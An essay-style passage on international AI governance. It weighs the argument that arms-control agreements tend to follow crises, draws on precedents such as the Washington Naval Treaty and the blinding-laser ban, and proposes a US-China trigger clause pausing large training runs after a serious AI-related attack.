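Leicht's precedents include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, signed when Britain could no longer afford the naval race, and the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme. In both cases, governments already understood the weapons. He recommends writing short, separable proposals that leaders could adopt in an emergency meeting, and briefing countries that often host or mediate talks, such as Switzerland and Qatar, before they need to act.

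His conclusion seems too strong, because states have occasionally agreed on prevention. In 1995 they banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. They added the ban as a protocol to a 1980 framework treaty. But these lasers were a narrow class of weapon that few armies considered essential, so the precedent is more encouraging for a ban on one use of AI than for a ceiling on all advanced models.

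The events of 2026 partly support Leicht. The September call cited real incidents, which suggests that shocks prompt governments to act. Those incidents were not enough to persuade the United States or China to join the Paris Call, but the two countries agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents the same month. Smaller accidents may therefore lead to arrangements for handling accidents, as Chernobyl led first to conventions on notification and assistance.

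Relying on a crisis is also risky, because the first disaster might be too large for a later agreement to help. Leicht himself warns that hurried talks can go badly, and cites the Treaty of Versailles as an example.

Governments that refuse a trigger clause today could still draft one for later. For example, American and Chinese officials could write a short text that would halt the largest training runs for 90 days after a serious AI-related attack, and list the data centres that each side would open to inspectors first. They wouldn't need to agree on how likely such an attack was, and they could revise the list whenever either country built a new site.
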